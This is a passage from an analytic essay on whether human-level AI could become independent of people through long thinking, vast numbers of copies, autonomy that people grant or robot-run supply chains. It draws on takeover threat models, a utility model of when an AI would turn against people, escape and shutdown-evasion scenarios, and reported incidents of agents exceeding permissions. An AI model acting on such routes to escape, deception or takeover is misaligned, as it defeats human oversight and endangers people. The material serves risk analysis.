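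How much knowledge an AI needs also depends on the degree of independence. Running unnoticed on somebody else's server takes skills that many people already have, so it wouldn't require a century of new science. Living without humans would require the AI to make its own chips and electricity, and even a century of new science might not be enough for that without factories. The knowledge would matter most between these two cases, for an AI that people are trying to shut down. But it would help only if the AI got it before those people did, and if the AI thinks at human speed, they would have the same century to work in.

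### Superintelligence as a step on the way

Suppose a human-level AI thinks for decades, designs a superintelligence and becomes free with its help. Critics can say that superintelligence was necessary and that the long thinking only delayed it.

Whether they are right depends on what "necessary" means. The example refutes the claim that a system must already be superintelligent when it starts to break away, since its system was only human-level at that point. But the example is fully consistent with the claim that no AI will become independent until a superintelligence exists somewhere.

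In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable escapes and gathers resources before it becomes a superintelligence. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow version of events. Galvanic, the company that makes Sable, could have told it to improve itself as much as possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it entirely plausible that this would have easily led to superintelligence.

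If little research is needed, a long thinker would soon reach this step. Byrnes's upper guess in *Foom & Doom 1* is 30 person-years, or 60,000 hours of work, which a system running nonstop at human speed would finish in just under seven years. Byrnes also expects the brain-like AI he predicts to need very little computing power for training, so a system with modest hardware might be able to build what it had designed. An escape plan that took more than seven years to work out would then be slower than building a superintelligence.

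An AI might not want to improve itself. Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that a superintelligence would threaten people. The original could not be sure that the successor shared its goals or would let it survive. Salib allows that some AIs may be able to improve themselves without being able to see the danger, and that others may work out how to control a successor and go ahead safely.

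His argument helps the case for long thinking, because it gives a human-level AI a reason to seek independence by its own efforts. But caution by most AIs might not prevent a superintelligence. Even if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the hundredth may build one, and human developers may order the work regardless of what their AIs prefer.

A cautious AI could also build something less threatening than a full superintelligence. Nesov's AIs make specialised tools, and Sable makes a version of itself that is better at biomedicine but impaired so that it follows orders. An AI that gained independence with such tools would have used abilities beyond its own in one field, but no system would have surpassed humans in nearly all fields.

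It might build faster hardware instead. In an old argument about computing speed, two years of thinking are enough for a machine to double its own speed. The next doubling also takes two years of thinking, which the faster machine finishes in one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. On paper, the whole series ends after four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Physical limits would stop it long before then. But ten doublings from human speed would already make the machine 1,024 times faster than a human, which is a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. It would have become superintelligent without having any thought that a human couldn't have.

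## The case that numbers and physical self-sufficiency decide the matter

A person of ordinary intelligence who commands a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. Kaj Sotala uses this example in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* to show that enormous power does not require a superhuman mind. People who hold the third view of AI independence similarly think that how well or how long an AI thinks matters less than how many AI systems there are and what they physically control.

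### Crucial capabilities

In the usual takeover argument, superintelligence matters only because it would include the skills for a takeover. Sotala therefore considers an AI that has those skills and no others. He calls them crucial capabilities, and his main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI with one of them might be mediocre at nearly everything else. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter his post summarises, adds in its abstract that these capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and full superintelligence. The skill the AI would need depends on the defences it faced.

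Sotala also sets a lower bar for success than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which would allow complete world domination. Sotala's standard is a major strategic advantage, enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he takes to mean serious harm around the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would meet his standard but not Bostrom's.

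But the AI would no longer exist, so it would not be independent. The lower bar matters for independence mainly because an AI that could do so much damage might threaten people into leaving it alone. Sotala thinks an AI with no plan to rule the world might still turn on its creators to gain more freedom of action and protect itself from stronger AIs.

Whether a fairly weak AI would take that risk depends on its alternatives. The full chapter, available in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), includes a simple model by the researcher Carl Shulman. A rational AI turns against people if

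P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

where P is its chance of success and U is how much it values each outcome. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. It will then act if its chance of success is above 20%. If it expects a rival AI to seize control soon, cooperation may be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% is enough.

An AI that depends on people needs a higher chance of success to make an attack worthwhile. If it runs on electricity from human power stations, it may lose most of what it gains when its attack shuts them down. If that reduces the value of success from 100 to 25, with cooperation still worth 20, the AI needs a better than 80% chance of success for an attack to be worth more than cooperation. Sotala lists a high level of existing automation among the things that make an attack more likely, because an AI that needs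 fewer workers has less to lose by harming them.

### Autonomy that people grant

An AI may not have to outwit anyone to get money, machines and freedom of action. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala gives several reasons why people might hand these over. A company whose competitors let AI run their businesses may have to do the same to keep up. Developers may be confident that their system is safe, or may come to see it as a kind of child and think it wrong to confine it. Someone who is dying, or losing a war, may release a dangerous AI because even a small chance of rescue is better than none.

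Businesses already accept some of this risk. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, yet financial firms still trust algorithms with enormous sums. Armed forces also have reasons to want fast machines. Some missile-defense systems give the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a real decision.

An AI could be in charge while still confined. Sotala imagines an adviser whose recommendations people have learned to trust. Its users may lack the time or confidence to check each one, and following its advice helps them avoid blame if something goes wrong.

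An AI that runs a company with its owners' consent is not independent as long as they can withdraw that consent. But they may gradually lose the ability to do so, for instance if nobody remembers how to run the business without the AI. In one of Sotala's scenarios, people know that relying on AI is risky but have built too much around it to stop. The AIs in that scenario gain independence by being useful, so they don't need superintelligence or a thousand years of thinking to plan an escape.

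*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their permissions. In one, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. These incidents show that agents can reach the first degree of independence without superintelligence or years of thought, at least when people have already given them computers and tools. They don't show that the agents could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, and there is no known case of agents becoming independent.

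### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the best-known argument from numbers in *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Such a population would be alarming even if none were unusually clever, and he thinks a large population of human-level AIs should worry us for the same reason.

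His estimate of the population starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Using figures based on an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The hardware that performed the training could then supply

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

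of running time. So whoever trained the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 6% of the five billion people of working age. Since the copies never rest, they would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people who each worked 2,000 hours a year.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be about 32 million of them. But Karnofsky treats his figure as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more efficiently.

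Karnofsky's calculation gives a total of 317 million years of thinking, far more than advocates of long thinking usually ask for, but no copy thinks for longer than a year. His argument therefore relies on the number of copies. Humanity gains experience eight billion times as fast as one human-speed mind, but only about 25 times as fast as Karnofsky's population of copies.

More recent estimates make large numbers look realistic, although what each copy could do is less certain. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026 their organisation, Epoch AI, reported that companies were building enough computing capacity to support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Chan and colleagues think that once AI systems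 reach expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe. Human allies might rent servers for them, so that the property officially belonged to people, or the AIs might appear to work for a company while secretly pursuing their own plans. He also considers a world where people run only a few human-level AIs. Unused computers would then be everywhere, and one escaped AI could use them to run more copies of itself. This version of the argument depends on that AI being good at breaking into computers, as well as on numbers.

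This argument assumes that the AIs would cooperate with one another against people. Karnofsky deliberately leaves aside whether or why they would. If their goals conflicted, 300 million AIs might be no more united than the people of a country that size.

Large numbers also help less where work is hard to divide. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on parallel work could delay very rapid progress even after AI research is fully automated. These limits should matter less for jobs such as running servers or earning money, which are easier to divide than a scientific discovery.

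Sotala's chapter gives another reason to focus on populations. Magnus Vinding and others have argued that much of what looks like individual intelligence comes from access to other people's tools and knowledge. A human-level AI working alone would lose most of that advantage, however long it thought, and might do best by trading peacefully with people. J. Storrs Hall suggested that AIs would eventually prefer to trade with one another, because they could exchange ideas much faster than people can. In his scenario, the AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about five billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

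### What a self-sufficient AI population would have to maintain

Even five billion AIs would stop when the power failed. Cotra's proposed milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a self-sufficient AI population, therefore includes all the machinery the AIs would need to survive without people.

Such a population would first have to avoid shutting down. With hardware like today's, robots would have to keep the power supply working and repair the buildings housing the chips, then replace both as they wore out. To grow, the AIs could start by making their software more efficient so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually they would need more hardware, so robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials,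 cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and prepare for dangers like geomagnetic storms.

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She said AIs did not yet have the necessary abilities.

Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AIs were able to run every power station in the world, but people had never installed the robots they would need. If everyone died, the AIs might not be able to build those robots before the grid failed. Cotra thinks this dependence on deployment is useful because it forces people to say how quickly industry will adopt AI. She expects companies to automate chip production and the rest of the supply chain as soon as they can, and expects regulation and physical bottlenecks to delay them by a couple of years at most.

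Timothy B. Lee is much more sceptical. In his conversation with Cotra, he gave a median estimate of 50 years, a less than 10% chance of reaching the milestone within 20, and a 10 or 20% chance of never reaching it. He has reported on delivery robots and self-driving cars, and has seen machines that worked well in demonstrations take many years to spread.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their control software is poor, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, and a human body can work for decades while repairing itself. A robot that has to return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out can't replace a human worker.

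Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the workers' knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replied that companies would have a financial reason to train AIs on that knowledge, and that very capable AIs could work out much of the rest by reading and experimenting. Her forecast therefore depends on considerably more intelligent AI as well as more machinery.

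### Why thinking cannot supply missing machines

An AI can design a machine by thinking, but something that already exists has to build it. Chip production, for example, can take more than a thousand process steps, and some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). An AI that understood every step perfectly would still need equipment and chemicals made by other industries.

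Robots have supply chains of their own. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most could do little useful work. The part closest to limiting production is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. A typical humanoid in their analysis needs six planetary reducers, one of the three main types, and the world makes about three million of these a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would supply only 500,000 robots a year.

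Cotra guesses that AI systems currently depend on tens of millions of people. At 500,000 robots a year, replacing ten million of those people one for one would take 20 years. But if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots.

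Better thinking could reduce the amount of machinery an AI needs. Lee suggested that people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs for robots with clumsy hands. Cotra considers a more radical possibility, that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This would avoid most of the robot supply chain, and it is the best reason to think superintelligence could matter more than existing machinery. But humans or robots would still have to do the first laboratory work.

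*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how an AI economy might get past this stage. At first, AIs design robots and manage the human workers who build them. Later, the machines extract materials, assemble more robots and build new factories and power stations, until the industrial base can keep doubling without human labour. Sotala similarly argues that when AIs design ever faster hardware for themselves, people limit the pace as long as they are needed to manufacture it.

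### What critics of takeover scenarios doubt

Some critics think writers on AI takeover badly underestimate these practical difficulties. Weapons and other new technologies require special factories, long testing and skills that people learn only by doing the work. Even with a superpower's backing, the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and a new AI working in secret would have far fewer resources.

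The critics also doubt that more researchers would bring much faster progress. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but neither science nor the economy has clearly accelerated. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of extremely fast AI progress seriously, but they too accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

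Recruiting human helpers might not be easy either. Leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty partly through personal presence and a record of success, which an AI communicating by text or video might struggle to match. It could use a human figurehead but would then depend on that person. Governments could also freeze its money and blockade any territory it held.

These are good objections to stories in which an AI starts with almost nothing and defeats the world within months. They are weaker if people build the factories and robots themselves because it is profitable, and then put AIs in charge. The AIs then wouldn't need a secret weapons programme, and most people working for them would just be doing their jobs.

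The more people an AI still relied on, the more persuasion it would need. Lee thinks AIs could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people willing to follow orders, and he hopes people would refuse. Cotra worries more about the point when an AI population needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of helpers, willing or threatened, might then be enough to keep it running.

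## Whether more steps can replace a better mind, in theory

Almost nobody can multiply two six-digit numbers at a glance, but most people can do it in a few minutes with a pencil. The pencil lets them write down partial results and build on them, without making them any cleverer. Computer scientists have proved something similar about transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. These proofs are the best theoretical support for long thinking, but the same branch of theory explains why extra steps sometimes achieve almost nothing.

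### What a chain of thought adds

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, the model combines each list with information from other lists and does a small calculation on the result. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of this to produce its next token, whether it is asked for the capital of France or the result of a thousand card shuffles. It processes all the lists in a layer at once, so the total amount of arithmetic is enormous, but no line of reasoning is more than 100 rounds long.

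A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers, removes this limit. After writing each token, the model adds it to its input and runs through all the layers again, so later passes can use the results of earlier ones.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task about rearranging five objects. Small models had to work out the result of a list of shuffles done in order. Most models that answered at once were right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle did well. The researchers also trained some models on the same intermediate results but made them produce every result at once, without reading the earlier ones. These did worse, which suggests that the extra steps mattered and not just the extra information in training.

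Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of steps it writes. Their results are about what happens as the length of the question, n, grows:

| Steps before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At best slightly more: problems that need very little memory |
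| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems a reasonably small circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. For a question of 1,000 tokens, log n is only about 10, so a handful of extra steps adds little, while a thousand or a million can add a lot.

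The proofs that extra steps help rely on an idealised transformer. Its numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer, each attention head (the part that collects information) averages evenly over the positions it selects, and the model rescales its numbers in a nonstandard way. Li and colleagues instead used fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. They proved that T steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, because the model can compute one gate per step and write down the result. Without a chain of thought, such a model cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. But their theorem allows a different model for each question length, so it doesn't guarantee one model that works for all lengths.

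Both theorems are about what some setting of a transformer's internal numbers could do, and training might never find that setting. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, says that a central challenge is connecting them to the behaviour of real trained models. It also notes that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, although specialists believe it is.

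### Steps that have to come in order

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems are inherently serial, meaning that no reasonably sized network can solve them in a small number of layers. One of their examples is predicting how a large number of colliding objects will move. They introduce the idea with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so extra people mostly have to wait.

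Their simplest example is Rule 110, which generates rows of black and white cells one after another. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules describe the whole system. Yet as far as anyone knows, the only general way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row is to work through the rows before it, so a million computers would not finish a million times sooner.

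This gives long thinking an advantage over using many systems at once. One system can do the work of 300 by taking 300 times as long, provided it can store the results. But 300 systems cannot always do the work of one that runs 300 times longer, because on a serial problem, continuing one another's reasoning takes at least as long as having one system do it all. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) found problems about connections in networks where matching one long chain of thought would take exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found in experiments on tasks with many dependent steps that voting among parallel answers fell well short of sequential reasoning.

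Escape planning may be less serial than Rule 110. Liu and colleagues stress that their argument is about the hardest cases of a problem, and that fast parallel methods may solve most cases that come up in practice or approximate the answer well enough. The essayist Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, makes a similar point about linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources. Parallel computers probably can't speed it up much in the general case, but fast approximate solvers usually exist.

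### Search that outgrows extra time

Extra steps help much less when the number of possibilities multiplies with every decision. Suppose a system can now solve problems of size 50, and it gets to run 1,000 times longer. How much larger a problem it can solve depends on how quickly the work grows:

| Steps needed for size n | Largest size after running 1,000 times longer |
|---|---|
| n | 50,000 |
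| n² | about 1,580 |
| n³ | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | about 60 |

In the last row, each extra unit of size doubles the work. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, a thousand times more work allows only about ten more units.

A program that guesses a million secret keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 13 days and every 50-bit key in about 36 years. Trying every 128-bit key, an ordinary length today, would take it about 10²⁵ years.

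If an encryption key is random and the encryption has no flaw, a superintelligence could not guess the key much better than an ordinary mind could. Exponential search therefore limits both. A better mind has an advantage only where it can avoid most of the search, for example by noticing that someone has stored the key in an unprotected file.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a cleaner example. Anyone who compares the two numbers can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one per hole. Standard logic-solving programs given this problem tried one arrangement after another without detecting the overall reason why none could work. Even with 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 10¹¹ ways to assign them, and researchers have proved that large classes of such methods need exponentially many steps.

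A difference in judgement can have the same effect on planning. Suppose a plan has 20 decisions with ten options each, and only one combination works. A planner that checks one combination per second would need about three trillion years to check all 10²⁰. A better planner that can immediately rule out eight wrong options at each decision has only 2²⁰ combinations left, which take 12 days to check. No realistic amount of extra time would let the first planner match this by checking every combination.

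### Running out of room

In Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems, the model can always look back at everything it has written. Real models can't always do this, because their context window sets a fixed limit on how much text they can read at once. *Position* (2026) therefore argues that the range of problems a real system can solve depends heavily on how it manages its context.

A fixed memory also limits how long thinking can remain useful. A machine with three bits of memory has 2³ = 8 possible states. If it gets no input and makes no random choices, its present state determines the next one. After eight steps at most, it must return to a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself. A machine with M bits has 2ᴹ states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ steps.

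This limit is very distant for a real computer. A machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a machine might stop making progress much sooner. Once its notes are full, it has to erase something before it can record a new idea, and it may later waste time rediscovering what it erased.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer of fixed size can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to the transformer's context window. It can't solve problems that need more memory, however long it thinks.

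A long computation often needs surprisingly little memory. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a program can search for a solution by keeping track of the current position, even if the search takes a huge number of steps. Li and Wang also cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that any computation of t steps can be done in memory proportional to √(t log t). Ignoring constant factors, a trillion steps could be done with about six million memory cells, although the version that saves memory may take much longer.

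Memory limits are therefore unlikely to stop a long thinker that has a large disk and uses it well. But an AI can't get a larger disk just by thinking. Its owners have to provide one, or it has to take one, and taking one would already be part of the escape.

### Trying again and again

A system may also use its time to make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

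1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 300, this is about 95%, so a system that almost always fails on its first try can become fairly reliable. If p = 0, the formula gives zero for every k. A probability of one in 10³⁰ is practically the same as zero, because no one could make enough attempts for the difference to matter.

An average success rate may not show which of these cases applies. Suppose a system succeeds on 1% of its first attempts at a set of problems. It may have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case 300 attempts will solve about 95% of them. Or it may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, so extra attempts add nothing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of models trained on automatically checked answers, warns that this training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the share of problems it solves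 in 256 tries.

Feedback greatly improves these odds. Guessing a random 20-letter password all at once could take 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, attempts. If the computer confirmed each correct letter separately, 520 attempts would be enough. Aaronson makes a similar comparison between evolution and a tornado that assembles an aeroplane from scrap. The tornado would succeed eventually, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution can keep partial successes and build on them. Extra time helps a long thinker most on problems where it, too, can build on partial successes.

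The system must also recognise a correct answer when it finds one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), models given enough attempts produced at least one correct answer to more than 95% of the problems in one test, but common methods of picking the correct answer stopped improving at about 100 attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* why a faulty check limits what more attempts can achieve. For example, suppose a system makes 10,000 plans, of which 100 would work. All 100 pass its check, but so do 1% of the 9,900 bad plans, which adds 99 more. An approved plan therefore has about a 50% chance of working, and that chance would be the same after a million plans. If a better planner made plans that worked half the time, about 99% of those that passed the same check would work.

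Checking each plan several times would help if the mistakes were independent. But a mind that misses a flaw once may well miss it again for the same reason. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore allows for correlated errors in its model of how to divide computation between making attempts and checking them.

### Possible in principle and possible in time

Deutsch claims that all general minds could eventually understand the same things. He wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", only faster human thinking with more working memory. When a reader raised this argument, the mathematician Häggström replied in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022) that by the same reasoning he couldn't lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess. The reader objected that Deutsch had never claimed people couldn't lose.

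More steps may be able to replace a better mind in principle, but that doesn't help an AI that has to win in practice. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could in principle work out perfect play, yet they could still lose every game. Aaronson puts the work at very roughly 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take about 3 × 10⁴³ years at a billion steps per second.

Deutsch's claim can be tested against the main argument of Aaronson's essay, that some differences in quantity are so large that people should treat them as differences in kind. One example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Similarly, a computer could find any proof 1,000 bits long by checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, but the stars would burn out long before it finished. An AI that could work something out eventually might therefore still take too long for the answer to help it escape.

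Complexity theory also addresses the gap between following an explanation and finding one. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but would need longer to find the factors of 1,591 on their own. P versus NP is the general question of whether every problem with easily checked answers can also be solved efficiently, and nearly all computer scientists expect that the answer is no.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson imagines a mind that surpasses von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. His idea of superintelligence therefore includes more than speed and memory.

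Complexity theory offers no way to calculate how many years a human-level system would need to escape from a particular data centre. Its results describe how work grows as problems get larger, while an escape is a single problem of fixed size. Aaronson acknowledges that such results can be irrelevant to a particular case if the constant factors are extreme. No one has proved that P and NP differ, so there is no realistic hope of proving that escape requires superhuman insight.

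### Using time to find a better method

A long thinker could spend part of its time looking for a better method than the one it started with. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is a completely general way to do this. It runs every possible program side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), it takes up to 2ˡ times as long to solve a problem as the fastest possible program, where l is that program's length in bits.

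If the best program is 20 bits long, the search may take about a million times as long as running that program directly. If the program is 100 bits long, about as much as 12 characters of ordinary text, the factor is about 10³⁰. Levin search also works only when the system can check answers quickly. Marcus Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5 by searching for mathematical proofs about programs, but that search adds a fixed amount of time. Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *The New AI* that this added time can also make the method useless in practice.

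Li and Wang point out that a single transformer of fixed size could in principle run Levin search. So even a modest system can have the general ability to discover better methods, but searching blindly may take impossibly long.

People rarely search blindly. Factoring an n-digit number by trying every possible divisor takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, while the best method Aaronson describes takes roughly 2 to the power of n^(1/3). Mathematicians reached it by improving on earlier methods, which they could test on smaller numbers. A patient AI could learn in the same way, but its quality of thought would then improve, so time alone would not explain its success.

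Extra thinking time makes up for some weaknesses better than others. A system that is only slower, or that can combine fewer facts in one step, can compensate by taking more steps, as long as it has enough space to store its notes. A poor sense of which options are worth trying is much harder to make up for, unless the system can learn from partial successes or from what others have written. Extra time helps least with poor judgement about finished plans, because a system that approves bad plans will keep approving them however long it thinks.

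For the same reason, long thinking should help an AI more with hacking than with persuading an engineer. The AI can test a hacking program on a copy of the target computer, but the first real test of its persuasion is the attempt on the engineer.

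## What experiments find when AI systems think longer

Researchers can give an AI model a thousand tokens to answer a question, then ask it again and allow a million. The model stays the same, so any consistent improvement comes from the extra computation. Computation used to answer a question, rather than to train the model, is called test-time compute. Experiments since 2021 have roughly measured the benefit of adding test-time compute, and have also found questions on which it makes almost no difference.

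### Exchanging training for thinking

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a 2021 paper by Andy Jones, measured how much thinking can substitute for training. Jones trained programs to play Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. The programs searched through possible continuations before each move, and Jones varied the amount of training and search. A program with ten times more training needed about 15 times less search to play equally well.

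At the same rate, a program with a tenth of the training needs about 15 times as much search to keep up. If the rate held that far, a program with a thousandth of the training would need about 15³ = 3,375 times as much. If its opponent took a minute over each move, the less-trained program would need more than two days per move, assuming both searched equally fast.

So in Hex, thinking can replace training, though each further cut in training takes steadily more thinking. But Hex is an unusually favourable case, because a program has the exact rules, can simulate any line of moves and can always determine who has won. An AI planning an escape would have no equally exact model of its guards.

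In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that extra thinking can also substitute for a larger language model on some problems. They gave one of Google's smaller models competition mathematics problems and let it use extra computation either to revise its answers or to search among many partial solutions. On problems the model could already solve some of the time, it could beat a model about 14 times larger when both used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little, and it was better to use the computation to train a larger model.

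For both methods, Snell and colleagues had to do some additional training, teaching one model to revise and another to judge the steps of a solution. Developers have since trained models directly to reason at length, so the exchange rate from 2024 may no longer apply. The limit on the hardest problems matters more to the dispute about independence, and it appears again in tests of much newer models.

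### Humans and AI agents over 32 hours

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning research problems. When both had two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from each extra hour. This fits the view that speed and time help little without some other ability that the experts had and the agents lacked. But the 32 hours were split across several separate attempts, of which the researchers counted the best, so the result is weak evidence about very long individual runs.

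The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security firm Irregular to give models much larger computing budgets than usual on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger budgets rarely made much difference until late 2025, because many models lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly. Models from around November 2025 on could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal.

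In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR's more recent tests also show fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. RE-Bench therefore shows how agents used extra hours in 2024, but it is a poor guide to how they use them now.

### What tens of millions of tokens buy

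In AISI's hacking tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for 25 times as many tokens. If the trend continued, the model would reach 55% at 1.25 billion tokens and 80% at about 31 billion.

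With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even at $60 per 50 million tokens, a run of 31 billion tokens would cost less than $40,000. A company could easily pay that, and so could an AI that had found a way to earn money. However, nobody has shown that the trend continues to 31 billion tokens.

Some successes do come very late. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One of the longest tests is The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens in such tests and thinks recent models would probably improve further with more.

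The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task a person can do in a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's task. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

These budgets are enormous compared with those of a few years ago but small compared with the amount of thought involved in the claim about long thinking. A career of 80,000 hours contains 2,000 weeks of 40 hours, so a task worth several weeks covers less than 1% of it. The budgets also include the text a model reads, so a run of 50 million tokens contains far fewer than 50 million steps of thought.

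*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other subjects show the same pattern. The researchers gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model tried each problem ten times. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its text grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

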